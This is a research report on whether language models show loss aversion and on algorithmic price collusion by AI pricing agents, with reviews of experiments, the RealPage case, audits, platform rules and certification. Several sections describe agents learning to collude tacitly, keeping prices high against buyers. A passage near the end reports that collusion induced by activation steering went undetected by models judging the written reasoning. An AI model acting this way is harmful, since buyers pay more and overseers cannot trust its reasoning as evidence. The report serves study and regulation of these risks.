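People write about losses differently from gains, and a language model may learn to do the same from its training text without anybody intending it.

In *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, Payne (2025) gave five models, including GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, stories with three options that have the same average result: a certain 0.5 points, an even chance of 1 point, or a one-in-four chance of 2 points. One version of each story presented the points as gains, and the other as a way to prevent or reverse a loss. The table shows how often the models chose the certain option.

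| Story | Gains | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Final minutes of a championship game | 89% | 8% |
| Border dispute | 68% | 25% |
| Naval crisis | 55% | 24% |
| Trade restrictions | 82% | 88% |
| Business merger | 62% | 66% |
| Career change | 42% | 87% |

Prospect theory predicts that people gamble more when they face losses. The models did so in the scenarios about sport and military crises, but they did the opposite when choosing a career. In the merger scenario, which is the closest of these to a pricing decision, the wording made almost no difference, and no model chose the riskiest option.

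These choices can't show how heavily the models weigh losses, because every outcome within each version is on the same side of zero and λ cancels out. They can only show that the models treat gains and losses differently, and even that is doubtful for the game, because a team 15 points behind with two minutes left has good reason to gamble.

Payne also gave GPT-4o and o3 the same choices in mathematical notation, without a story. The models were indifferent in 396 of 400 answers, and when they had to pick an option, they always picked the certain one. Payne concludes that the bias is in the language. But o3's written solutions start from a linear value function, which the problem apparently specified, and indifference is the only correct answer under such a function. A better control would drop the story without specifying how to value the outcomes.

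A model's training text also includes research about loss aversion. Yechiam and Tarabeih tested how such research affects models by putting the abstract of a meta-analysis in the prompt before offering the gambles described in the last section. GPT-4o's λ was 1.79 after an abstract that reported a human average of 1.96, and 1.04 after one that reported 1.07. Without an abstract it was 1.09. Qwen2.5 72B's λ also rose, but only from 1.05 to 1.17. GPT-4o showed more loss aversion even though the research describes it as a bias. If training text has the same effect, research on loss aversion could make later models more loss averse, much as papers on algorithmic collusion might make them more collusive.

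However, the prompt told the models to use "only the information provided", so they may have answered as the people in the research would have. Another experiment omitted that instruction and described an invented study in which people were either loss averse or inclined to favour gains. GPT-4o's loss-aversion coefficient (λ) averaged about 1.24 after the first description and 1.07 after the second, and Qwen's averaged 1.74 and 0.93. Changing the invented study's sample size from 10,583 participants to 43 made almost no difference, so the models copied the behaviour regardless of the strength of the evidence.

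In all these experiments, the text was in the prompt when the model chose, where it probably has much more influence than one paper among billions of training pages. The experiments show that models can copy loss aversion from text, but not that they learned any from their training text.

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) describes a test of whether a model's bias comes from pretraining or finetuning. Researchers take two models pretrained on different text and finetune a separate copy of each on each of two sets of example instructions and answers, which produces four models. A bias from pretraining should appear in both copies of the same original model, while a bias from finetuning should appear in both models trained on the same set. To test for loss aversion, researchers would measure λ in all four models, using gambles with both a possible gain and a possible loss.

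### Further training

Later training can remove habits that a model picked up from text. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models and 360 people the same choices between risky options. The models fell into two groups. Reasoning models, such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, made choices that closely matched those based on average payoffs, with correlations between 0.86 and 1. Whether the options appeared as gains or losses hardly affected their choices. For conversational models, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the correlations were below 0.5. Their choices depended on the order and wording of the options, and the gain or loss wording affected them more than it affected people.

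Open models allow a closer comparison because developers publish different versions of the same model. The versions trained for mathematical reasoning consistently belonged to the first group. The conversational and reasoning versions of Olmo 3 started from the same pretrained model, so the pretraining text can't explain the difference between them. Ge and colleagues found no systematic effect from training on people's preferences or from reinforcement learning. They suspect that the difference arises before those stages, when the model learns from example answers.

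Little of this difference is clearly loss aversion. The fitted formula suggests that the conversational version of Qwen2.5 7B chose almost at random among losses, while its mathematical version chose consistently. When Ge and colleagues fitted the usual formula, which includes a loss-aversion parameter λ, several models got a λ of 1,000, the highest value allowed, because the data could not separate the effect of λ from that of consistency.

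Payne found no systematic difference between models that reason before answering and those that don't. The two results are compatible if reasoning helps mainly when a model can calculate which option is best. In Payne's stories every option had the same average result, so even a model that calculated correctly needed some other reason to choose. A seller also can't calculate whether to cut its price if it doesn't know how its rival will respond.

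**Objectives with a reference point.** Some training methods contain a reference point by design. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which trains a model on answers that people have marked as good or bad. It assigns each answer a value:

good answer: λ_D × σ(β × (r − z₀))
bad answer: λ_U × σ(β × (z₀ − r))

Here r is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the model's current probability of giving this answer to its probability before this training. The reference point z₀ is roughly the average of r over the answers the model might give. The function σ maps any number to the range between 0 and 1, β controls how quickly it levels off, and λ_D and λ_U are the weights on good and bad answers. If training has doubled the probability of a good answer, r is 0.69, which is 0.49 above a reference point of 0.20.

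The reference point helps the model learn. Without it, scores fell by about four points on a mathematics test and a general reasoning test. But the formula measures gains and losses in the probability of giving an answer, not in money. By default, it weighs gains and losses equally (λ_D = λ_U = 1), and Ethayarajh and colleagues generally got the best results when good answers had a total weight between 1 and 1.5 times that of bad ones, the reverse of loss aversion.

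Developers can choose other weights. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest giving bad answers more weight where avoiding harm matters most, such as in preventing toxic language. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) adapts the idea to programs that control movement, with separate weights for safe and unsafe behaviour. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) builds on the same objective to train models on code.

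A model trained this way might still learn loss aversion about money, but it would more likely learn it from what people approved of than from the formula. If people preferred cautious financial advice, any method that learns from their judgments would pass that preference on. Researchers could test the formula itself by training copies of one model on the same answers with different ratios of λ_U to λ_D and then offering them gambles. Ethayarajh and colleagues varied the weights, but they measured scores in subjects such as mathematics and coding.

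### Rewards and baselines

In reinforcement learning, programmers often subtract a baseline, such as the average reward, from each reward before they update the program. A result above the baseline then counts as positive and one below it as negative. Subtracting a baseline doesn't by itself create a preference, even though the baseline looks like a reference point.

Suppose a program chooses each action a with probability π(a) and receives a reward R(a). A common method changes the program's settings by an average of

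Σ π(a) × R(a) × ∇log π(a),

where ∇log π(a) is the change in settings that makes action a more likely. Subtracting a baseline b from every reward adds −b × Σ π(a) × ∇log π(a). Since π(a) × ∇log π(a) equals ∇π(a), this extra term is

−b × Σ ∇π(a) = −b × ∇(Σ π(a)) = −b × ∇1 = 0.

The probabilities always add up to 1, so no change in the settings can alter their sum, and the baseline drops out.

For example, a program might charge a high price 60% of the time, earning 34 each time, and otherwise charge a low price, earning 22 each time. A single setting controls how strongly it favours the high price. When the program updates this setting, it multiplies the reward by 0.4 if it chose the high price and by −0.6 if it chose the low price.

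| | Update after high price | Update after low price | Average update |
|---|---|---|---|
| No baseline | 0.4 × 34 = 13.6 | −0.6 × 22 = −13.2 | 2.88 |
| Baseline of 30 | 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 | −0.6 × (−8) = 4.8 | 2.88 |

Programmers use the baseline because it makes the individual updates smaller and less erratic. It doesn't change what the program learns on average, as long as it doesn't depend on the action being evaluated. Several other design choices do change what the program learns.

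**Asymmetric rewards.** If the programmer multiplies shortfalls from the baseline by 2.25, the program learns to be loss averse. Suppose one price earns a certain 30, and another earns 42 or 20 with equal probability, which averages 31. With a baseline of 30, the safe price scores 0 and the risky one scores ½ × 12 − ½ × 2.25 × 10 = −5.25, so the program learns to prefer the safe price, although the risky one earns more on average.

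Programmers sometimes cap rewards, which is called clipping, to keep training stable. If a firm in the test market caps its program's reward at the monopoly profit of 33.75, a price cut brings no extra reward and δ* falls from 0.39 to zero. Capped bonuses have the same effect on managers. A cap of 40 would lower δ* only to 0.35.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the learning method that Deng and colleagues tested in pricing markets, clips, or limits, the credit a program gets for making an action more likely in one round of training. If an action has become 1.5 times as likely, a typical limit counts a factor of only 1.2 when the action turned out well, but the full 1.5 when it turned out badly. Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore place PPO in the same family as their own method. But this asymmetry is a weak reason to expect a loss-averse program, because it affects the size of the learning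 steps and has no effect at the start of each round, before any probability has changed.

**Rewards relative to rivals.** An agent that is rewarded only for its lead over its rival has no reason to collude. Undercutting its rival from the monopoly price puts it about 21 ahead for a period. Its reward is zero both when the two firms hold the monopoly price and when they are in a price war, so the threat of a price war cannot deter it from undercutting, however patient it is.

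A milder form of comparison can matter too. In *Algorithmic pricing with independent learners and relative experience replay*, Han (2025) left the rewards of Q-learning programs unchanged but altered which past experiences they learned from. Each program stored its recent experiences and counted how often each price, in each situation, had earned it less than its rival. Programs "averse" to falling behind mostly relearned from prices that had rarely left them behind, while "tolerant" programs mostly relearned from prices that had often done so.

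In the standard test market, two tolerant programs reached an average profit gain Δ of 0.83, and they kept prices high even when paired with programs from other training sessions. For averse programs, Δ was mostly below zero, meaning they charged less than the competitive price. With three firms, the degree of tolerance that had produced 0.83 gave only 0.05, and a much higher degree gave 0.55. Han used ten runs for each two-firm setting.

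The programs' goal never changed, so this may reflect exploration more than preference. Han points out that tolerant programs relearn from periods in which their rival undercut them, and so explore more high prices. The result also depends on what the agent compares. When one firm had lower costs, comparing profit margins gave a Δ of 0.66, while comparing profits gave 0.53. Han adds that an earlier method, which made agents averse to inequality by building differences in reward into their goal, led to supracompetitive prices. That makes sense if agents dislike being ahead as well as behind, because a price cut puts them ahead.

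**Starting values.** High starting entries in a Q-learning table, which can make a program stop exploring too early, also act like an aspiration. Suppose a program counts only current profit, starts the entry for every price at 50 and earns 30 each time. With a learning rate of 0.15, the entry for a price falls to 47 after one try and about 34 after ten. At first a profit of 30 falls well short of the entry, but unlike a lasting reference point, this aspiration fades as the entries approach the real profits.

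A researcher can test for this effect by charging a fixed fee. If the fee lowers every profit by 28 and δ is 0.95, the value of every strategy falls by 28 ÷ (1 − 0.95) = 560. If the researcher also lowers every starting entry by 560, the whole table stays 560 lower throughout, so prices should be exactly the same as before, given the same random choices. If prices change when the researcher charges the fee but leaves the starting entries alone, the change comes from the starting values. If prices change even when the researcher lowers the entries too, something in the program treats zero or another fixed profit as special.

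### Figures in the prompt

A pricing agent's prompt contains many numbers that could serve as reference points, such as past prices, costs, a price ceiling, last month's profit and figures from the agent's own notes. Such a number can act as an anchor, which pulls an estimate towards it, or as a reference point, which divides results into gains and losses.

If an agent doesn't know the demand formula and its prompt mentions that the firm used to charge 1.90, it may guess that the best price is close to 1.90. This is anchoring, and it should disappear once the agent can calculate the profit from each price. An agent that knows the profits but still counts anything below its old profit as a loss has a reference point. The camera buyers who paid more after a high opening price could have been using that price as information about the seller's costs. The agents that held the ceiling price while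 a rival undercut them may also just have been following a prominent number.

Trading experiments have the same ambiguity. In *Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models*, Hashimoto, Takayanagi and colleagues (2025) told models that they had bought ten shares at 300 each and gave them the current price, their unrealised gain or loss, and the highest and lowest prices so far. The model then had to buy or sell. The table shows how many times it sold in 100 trials.

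| Current price | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Above 300 and at a record high | 97 | 86 |
| Above 300 but below an earlier peak | 85 | 87 |
| Below 300 but above an earlier low | 13 | 20 |
| Below 300 and at a record low | 10 | 7 |

Human investors also tend to sell shares that have gained and keep those that have lost, and economists often attribute this to loss aversion. The models' behaviour depended mostly on whether the price was above or below what they had paid. The earlier peak reduced GPT-4o's sales somewhat, and the earlier low increased Qwen's. The other two differences are small enough to be due to chance.

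Hashimoto and colleagues interpret this as loss aversion with several reference points. But a model that used 300 as an anchor for its forecast, expecting prices to return to their usual level, would also sell above 300 and buy below it. The prompt also included instructions to behave as an investor and explain its emotions, which may have encouraged the model to imitate people. A better test would state the exact chances of a rise and a fall, keep the price history the same, and change only what the agent had paid. The purchase price would then be irrelevant to predicting future prices, so any effect it had would suggest that the agent was using it as a reference point.

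Language models can also judge results against the alternatives available at the time. *Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2025) had four models choose repeatedly between simulated slot machines in fixed pairs. After each round, the prompt listed what both machines had paid. The models then chose between machines from different pairs. The full record was still in the prompt, so they only had to compare averages to pick the better machine.

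In one task, a machine that paid $18 on average was the better one in its pair, and a machine that paid $33 was the worse one in another pair. When the prompt stated which machine had paid more in each round, three of the four models strongly preferred the $18 machine to the $33 one. Across all tasks, adding these comparisons to the prompt raised the share of correct choices within the original pairs from 75% to 82% but lowered it in new pairs from 77% to 73%.

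Hayes and colleagues describe the models' behaviour with a simple formula:

value = (1 − ω) × absolute payoff + ω × relative payoff

Both payoffs run from 0 to 1. In the task above, where payouts ranged from about $12 to $39, the $18 machine has an absolute payoff of 0.22 and a relative payoff of 1, while the $33 machine has an absolute payoff of 0.78 and a relative payoff of 0. The $18 machine scores higher if ω is above about 0.36. The average ω was 0.11 with a neutral record and 0.26 with the comparisons, but it varied between tasks.

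The bias also appeared in Gemma 7B, which had received only the first stage of training, so later training isn't necessary to produce it. Hayes and colleagues ran the main experiments in early 2024. In earlier work, they had found that telling models to estimate the payoffs before choosing almost eliminated the bias. The formula gives losses no extra weight, but it does suggest that a pricing agent could behave differently if its history included a line such as "you earned 5 less than your rival", even though the agent could work out the difference itself.

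The form of the record also matters for loss framing and risk. When Ge and colleagues replaced stated probabilities with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs, the conversational models chose the option with the higher average payoff far less often, while the leading reasoning models changed much less. Pricing agents usually see this kind of history.

An agent that writes "our normal profit is 33" in its notes passes that reference point on to its later calls. Researchers can test this by changing the normal profit in the note while also stating the exact profit from every available choice. They can then erase the notes and the history. If the reference point disappears, it came from the deployment, and if it remains, it must come from the model or the rest of its instructions.

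### The firm's own targets

A firm may also give its agent a reference point deliberately, by telling it to reach a profit target or stay ahead of a competitor. Such instructions may pass on the incentives of the managers who write them. About 43% of S&P 500 companies reward executives partly for their results relative to other firms, according to research that Han cites. Pricing agents given the same goal have more reason to undercut rivals than agents that only maximise profit.

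The effect of a fixed target depends on its level. Suppose an agent in the test market cares only about how often it reaches its target, and its rival plays grim trigger at the monopoly price.

| Target per period | Holding the price (33.75) | Cutting once (41.17) | Price war (22.29) | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | reached | reached | reached | has no reason to prefer either |
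| 30 | reached | reached | missed | holds the price |
| 35 | missed | reached | missed | cuts the price |

However patient or impatient the agent is, it has no reason to cut its price when its target is 30, but it does cut when the target is 35, because otherwise it never reaches the target. A manager could therefore start a price war by raising the target from 30 to 35, without mentioning prices.

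Real instructions are rarely this strict, and the main pricing experiments told their agents to maximise profit without setting a target, so there is little evidence on how language models would respond to one. Researchers could run the same market with targets of 20, 30 and 35. They could tell some agents that missing the target has consequences, and others that the figure is last year's budget and no longer matters. If only the first group's choices change with the target, the agents are pursuing a goal the firm gave them. If the second group's choices change too, even though the agents know the profit from each choice, the model is turning an irrelevant figure into a reference point.

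## What is known from real markets, and what can regulators and platforms do?

Researchers outside a firm rarely know its costs, or even which software sets its prices, so evidence from real markets is much thinner than evidence from simulations. The clearest study is of German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Nobody published a list of the stations that bought it, so *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu, 2024) looked for stations whose pricing habits had changed abruptly, such as those that began responding to rivals much faster.

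Stations without a local rival earned no higher margins after adopting the software. Where two or three stations competed, margins rose only once all of them had adopted it. If the software had just been better at finding profitable prices, stations without rivals should have gained too, so the results suggest that margins rose because competition weakened. They don't show whether the programs punished price cuts. Stations that adopt the software may also differ from those that don't. The researchers tried to correct for this by using the adoption decisions of each brand's headquarters, which depend less on local conditions.

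Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, cite this study and similar findings from online retail as evidence that the risk is more than theoretical. In one of the retail studies, *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2023), Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay tracked the prices of allergy drugs at large online shops. Some shops could change their prices every hour, others only once a day or once a week, and the faster shops charged less.

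A difference in speed can raise prices without collusion. Suppose one firm in the test market sets its price first and the other always picks the most profitable reply. The slow firm does best by charging about 1.63, because it knows the fast one will undercut it anyway. The fast firm then charges 1.54. Both prices are above the competitive 1.47. Although neither firm threatens the other, the slow one earns 23.7 and the fast one 29.1, compared with 22.3 each at the competitive price.

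*The Rise of AI Pricing* (Jonathan Adams and co-authors, 2026) covers many more industries but measures adoption less directly. It counts a firm as an adopter if its job advertisements ask for AI skills and mention pricing. Adopters' markups, the gap between price and cost, grew faster than those of other firms. The paper's model of a single seller that uses AI to learn about demand can explain this, so higher markups alone are not evidence of collusion either.

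None of these studies isolates language-model agents. The petrol and drug data come from older software, and a job advertisement doesn't show which kind of program a firm later used. A study like the German one would require the date when each rival in a market switched to a language model, which firms seldom announce.

### The gap in the law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, applies to agreements between firms. The UK's Chapter I prohibition applies to agreements and "concerted practices", which roughly means knowing cooperation that stops short of an agreement. If two firms' agents read each other's public prices and both keep prices high, the firms may not have made an agreement or engaged in a concerted practice.

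*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), a position paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that this gap has become dangerous. According to the paper, tacit collusion has usually been tolerated because people rarely manage it, but that reason no longer holds once software makes it easy.

The opposing view is that a manager may lawfully watch a rival's prices and follow them, so a stricter rule for software would punish a firm for automating something its manager may do. Remedies are also a practical problem, because a court can order firms to stop talking to each other but can hardly order a firm to set prices as if it had no rivals. A ban on high prices wouldn't solve this, because prices can be high for many lawful reasons, as the position paper concedes.

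UK law partly avoids the problem. In its March 2026 statement, the CMA says it may be able to remedy coordination through a market investigation, without having to establish whether the firms reached an understanding or whether it was tacit or explicit. Such an investigation can change how a market works, but it doesn't lead to fines for past conduct. For illegal agreements, the CMA can fine a business up to 10% of its annual turnover, and it offers up to £250,000 to people who report a cartel, including one run through algorithms.

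### RealPage

The largest case so far concerns shared data, which existing law can address. RealPage, a Texas software company, sells programs that recommend rents to landlords. A 2022 ProPublica investigation drew attention to them, and renters soon sued RealPage and about 50 apartment owners and operators. The US Department of Justice (DOJ) sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six large landlords to the suit in January 2025.

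DOJ's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) explains the case against one of them, Willow Bridge, which manages more than 240,000 homes. Every day, landlords gave RealPage data that their rivals could not otherwise see, such as how many tenants had renewed and at what rent. RealPage's software used the data to recommend rents to competing landlords. DOJ made two claims:

- The landlords broke the law by sharing confidential data for use in each other's pricing.
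- By adopting the software and using it as designed, they agreed with RealPage to align their prices, since they understood that this was its likely effect.

Sivachandran and Paleja describe RealPage as a case of pricing systems that learned cartel-like behaviour from profit signals. But the DOJ's claims would be the same if the software used a fixed formula and learned nothing.

A federal judge approved DOJ's settlement with RealPage in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026). The terms DOJ (2025) published bar RealPage from using competitors' nonpublic data to recommend rents, with limited exceptions. RealPage may train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases. ProPublica reports that RealPage must also remove or redesign features that limit rent decreases or align prices among competitors.

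The settlement that DOJ proposed for Willow Bridge in July 2026 is stricter in some ways. The company may not use software trained on other landlords' nonpublic data of any age, and may not pool data from the different owners whose buildings it manages. If it uses an outside vendor's software, it must accept a monitor unless the vendor certifies that the product complies. DOJ may inspect the code of Willow Bridge's own pricing program.

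A federal court has approved settlements worth nearly $360 million that ended the renters' lawsuits, according to Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. After the US Justice Department's deal with RealPage, a group of states asked the court to let their own claims continue, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. One landlord, LivCor, had agreed to pay nine states $7 million, according to Law360's *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*.

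Because of the settlements, these courts never ruled on whether the landlords had colluded. The official site for the renters' case, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, says the settling companies deny wrongdoing and the court has not decided who is right.

The settlements also do little to address tacit collusion. In a July 2026 filing, DOJ counts the asking rents that landlords give to any prospective renter as public data. Two agents that watched each other's asking rents and kept their own high would not obviously break the new rules, and the language-model agents in the pricing experiments needed no more information than that.

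### State laws and federal warnings

California's Assembly Bill 325, passed in 2025, covers shared pricing algorithms in every industry. It bans using them as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and bans pressuring another business to adopt the prices they recommend. The ICML position paper highlights the law's protection for plaintiffs who allege collusion without direct evidence of a conspiracy. This protection makes it easier to bring a case, but winning one over a shared algorithm still generally requires proving such an agreement or such pressure. New York and Connecticut passed narrower laws the same year, aimed at software that sets rents.

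Federal officials have mostly tried to extend existing law to pricing algorithms. In May 2026 Daniel Glad, who leads criminal enforcement in DOJ's antitrust division, warned that firms sharing a pricing tool risk criminal prosecution as well as civil lawsuits, according to A&O Shearman's *U.S. DOJ signals criminal risk for AI-powered algorithmic pricing tools*. Hogan Lovells, another law firm, summarises the legal theory as follows. If competitors use a shared model knowing that it learns from their confidential data, that knowledge can prove a "meeting of the minds", and prosecutors would not need to show that prices rose.

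According to Mayer Brown (2026), Glad also raised questions that the division has not settled, including what counts as the agreement. Glad suggested that a general-purpose model could become "the collusive hub for anticompetitive spokes" because most AI providers train on users' inputs by default. This concern resembles the retraining problem that Cao and Hu describe and has the same weakness, because a business account may share no data with the provider.

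When software sets the price, Glad said, intent depends on what people knew and what they did with that knowledge, not on who wrote the code. This leaves unclear what happens to a firm that doesn't understand its own pricing model. Glad urged companies to find out what data they and other users give a tool, whether their confidential data train it, and what it recommends, according to Mondaq. DLA Piper (2026) points out that DOJ's compliance guidelines also cover whether a firm's risk assessment includes AI and pricing software. A firm that never asked these questions would have a poor compliance record, but that alone would not prove it had agreed to anything.

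### Telling agents not to collude

The CMA advises firms to test how their agents respond to different prompts and to consider adding explicit instructions against collusion. Such instructions are easy to add, but they can backfire. The ICML position paper tested several in the standard market with a small reasoning model, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. The averages come from 20 runs of 300 periods for each prompt.

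| Instruction to both agents | Average price | Profit gain Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | 1.67 | 0.44 |
| Maximise profit; your behaviour will be monitored | 1.62 | 0.28 |
| Maximise profit and avoid collusion | 1.90 | 0.19 |
| The same, with Wikipedia's definition of a cartel | 2.07 | 0.01 |

With the last two prompts, buyers paid more, and the firms earned less because so many buyers left. A compliance officer who looked only at profits would wrongly conclude that these prompts worked. Stronger models follow such instructions better. The researchers report that GPT-5.4 did so, and when Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to avoid collusion, it lowered its price almost to cost.

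Prompt wording that sounds harmless can also affect how agents behave. Jain and Kiran (2025), in *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, had two Gemini agents choose how much of two products to make. When the prompt stressed efficiency, each agent specialised in a different product after two rounds. When it told them to dominate the market, they took five rounds to specialise even partly. Each test lasted only ten rounds, so this is weak evidence. Jain and Kiran suggest that firms disclose their pricing prompts to regulators. But because a prompt's effect differs so much between models, a regulator could not judge it by reading it and would have to run it.

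### Auditing a seller's prices

A regulator could instead examine what an agent has done. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024), by Jason Hartline, Sheng Long and Chenhao Zhang, proposes an audit that measures a seller's regret, which is how much more the seller could have earned by charging a different price while its rivals' prices stayed the same. For each price the seller charged, the auditor checks whether another price would have earned more over all the periods in which the seller charged it. A seller that competes well should have almost no regret after enough periods.

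If both firms in the test market charge 1.70, each earns 30.4 per period but could have earned 32.1 by charging 1.57. The regret is 1.7, so both fail the audit. At the monopoly price the regret is 7.4, and at the competitive price it is zero. The audit doesn't require proof of agreement, punishment or intent, and it catches high prices whether they result from poor learning or from threats.

However, the auditor needs to know the seller's costs, which the seller has a reason to exaggerate. A price of 1.70 would be competitive if each unit cost 1.26 to make instead of 1. In a 2025 follow-up, Hartline, Chang Wang and Zhang acknowledge that sellers could pass the audit this way, and suggest that regulators accept only cost claims that are reasonable for the seller's industry. The auditor must also estimate how much the seller would have sold at prices it seldom or never charged. The follow-up's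 method assumes the worst case that fits the data, so a seller that never experiments with its prices may fail for lack of evidence.

The audit can also fail a firm that isn't colluding. In the earlier example of a slow and a fast seller, the slow one charges 1.63 and the fast one charges 1.54. If the fast seller's price were held fixed, the slow seller could have earned about 1.5 more by charging 1.50. The slow seller therefore fails the audit, while the fast seller passes and earns more. In reality, the fast seller would have responded to the lower price.

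### Platforms that reward price cuts

An online marketplace decides which sellers its customers see, so it can make undercutting more profitable. Justin Johnson, Andrew Rhodes and Matthijs Wildenbeest studied rules for doing this in *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (2023). Under the simplest rule, the platform shows buyers only the cheaper sellers.

If the platform in the test market showed only the cheapest product, choosing at random when prices were equal, two colluding sellers would each charge about 1.80 and earn 27.6 on average. A seller that charged slightly less would get every customer and earn about 55. It would gain by cheating if its δ was below 0.5, even if its rival responded by cutting its price to cost permanently, leaving both with no profit. Without the rule, δ* is 0.39.

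Patient sellers could therefore still collude, and buyers would be worse off than before, because they would pay a high price and see only one product. Their surplus would be about 29, down from 33 when both products are on sale at the monopoly price. If the rule broke the collusion and the price fell to cost, their surplus would be about 100, well above the 71.5 they get under ordinary competition.

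Johnson and colleagues therefore also designed a rule that takes past prices into account. A seller that undercuts its rival gains an advantage in later periods too, so the rival has more trouble winning customers back. In their simulations with Q-learning programs, lowering prices could require a rule like this, which treats sellers unequally.

These rules work only where one platform controls what buyers see, so they would not help in markets like petrol, where buyers don't purchase through a platform. The platform also has to want lower prices. A marketplace that takes a percentage of each sale gains from extra sales but earns less on each one when prices fall.

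### Changing what the agent learns

Sivachandran and Paleja try to remove the threat of punishment from the learning process itself. Their method, CURB, compares how an agent prices after its rival has held its price with how it prices after the rival has cut it. The difference between the two patterns is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences in the probability of each price. CURB then subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward:

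adjusted reward = profit − λ × total variation distance

Here λ is the strength of the penalty, not loss aversion. Suppose an agent charges 1.80 with probability 0.9 and 1.50 with probability 0.1 after its rival has held its price, but after a price cut the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8. The distance between the two distributions is ½ × (0.7 + 0.7) = 0.7. With λ = 0.2, the penalty is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 per period. In the founding Q-learning experiment, where profits are a hundredth of those in this report's examples, full collusion adds only 0.11 to a firm's profit, so this scheme would be unprofitable.

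Sivachandran and Paleja prove that, with two agents and a large enough penalty, no scheme of reward and punishment can be a resting point of the learning process. But both agents could still charge the monopoly price regardless of what the other did. CURB therefore also gives each agent invented experiences in which it cuts its price and its rival doesn't retaliate.

The table shows how pairs of Q-learning programs priced in the standard market after different kinds of training. The researchers trained two of the pairs under the platform rules and then removed the rules. Those two rows therefore show whether competitive pricing lasted without the rules, but they don't measure how well the rules work while they apply.

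| Training | Average prices | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.81 and 1.82 | 0.88 |
| Platform rule based on current prices | 1.45 and 1.72 | 0.07 |
| Platform rule that also uses past prices | 1.52 and 1.57 | 0.04 |
| CURB, λ = 0.2 | 1.47 and 1.47 | 0.00 |

Both parts of CURB were necessary. The penalty alone reduced collusion only partly, and the invented experiences alone hardly reduced it. A λ of 0.05 had almost no effect, and a market with three firms needed a λ of 0.5. The method also reduced collusion between deep Q-networks and between firms that chose quantities instead of prices.

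Like the forced-deviation test, though, the penalty doesn't distinguish retaliation from an ordinary competitive reply. It also doesn't depend on the size of the price change, because total variation distance doesn't measure that. An agent that always responds to a cut by lowering its price from 1.57 to 1.53 gets the same penalty as one that always lowers it to 1.47. In a market where costs change, CURB might therefore discourage sellers from matching a rival's legitimate price cut. The invented experiences also require a formula for demand, which a real firm doesn't have.

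CURB lowers profits, so a firm has no reason to install it voluntarily. It is also of little use against language-model agents, because firms usually don't train these agents themselves and the agents rarely punish price cuts.

### Damages and a new competitor

In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) tested three remedies on agents running the language model DeepSeek-V3.1, with the two prompts from Fish and colleagues. The table shows average prices over the last 50 of 300 periods, with seven runs for each combination.

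| Remedy | Profit prompt | Sales prompt | Competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 1.40 | 1.47 |
| A warning that the market is monitored | 1.58 | 1.45 | 1.47 |
| Expected damages | 1.51 | 1.43 | 1.47 |
| A third seller with random prices | 1.33 | 1.29 | 1.38 |

The damages follow an idea by the economist Joseph Harrington. In each period, the experiment deducted from a firm's profit its accumulated overcharge times the probability of detection, which rose with the market price. The agents didn't know the formula and saw only their profit after the deduction, yet in the last 50 periods those with the profit prompt charged just 2.5% more than the competitive price. By then, the deductions took about 5% of their profit.

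The damages have to grow with the overcharge. In Harrington's model of a cartel, a fixed fine alone doesn't change the price the cartel eventually settles on. At the monopoly price in the test market, each firm overcharges its customers by about 16.5 per period and gains 11.5 in profit. If a firm that was caught had to repay the overcharge once, the chance of being caught would have to be at least 70% to make collusion unprofitable. With triple damages, which US law allows in private antitrust cases, 23% would be enough.

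A real court would have to estimate the competitive price, which was known exactly in the experiment, and tacit collusion generally carries no damages. A firm would also face a rare lawsuit instead of a small deduction every period, and an agent that learns from its recent profits might not respond to that. Fines worked less well when a language model decided them. In the experiments for the ICML position paper, a copy of the pricing model acted as a warden, and the average price fell only from 1.67 to 1.64.

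The third seller had the largest effect, even though it set its prices at random around 1.47 and didn't try to undercut anyone. Any extra competitor would have caused some of the price drop, but the agents went below the new competitive price of 1.38, so they weren't just adjusting correctly to a more crowded market. A regulator can't simply create a seller, however. The ranking of the remedies is also uncertain, because there were only seven runs per combination and one model.

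### Certification before use

The ICML position paper proposes that agents pass a test of their behaviour before they may set prices in a real market. Reading their reasoning would not be a substitute, because the researchers could push prices from nearly competitive to highly collusive by altering the model's internal activations, without a matching change in how collusive its written reasoning looked to the seven models that judged it. The paper doesn't design a full test, but it sets out what one would need:

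- The test markets must stay off the public internet and change often, so that developers can't train models to pass.
- The agent must price close to the competitive level. A low Δ isn't enough, since prices far above the monopoly level also produce one.
- It must face a range of opponents, including copies of itself, known colluders and known competitors.
- The certificate covers one prompt template. Changing the instructions or retraining the model makes it void.

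Testing an agent against varied opponents makes sense because results depend heavily on which agents meet and how firms deploy them. For the same reason, each certificate applies only narrowly. An agent that competes in a simulated market with two sellers may not compete in a real market with five sellers, different costs and a longer record of past prices. A firm that changes its prompt every week would need a new certificate every week, unless the regulator accepted broader certificates that prove less.

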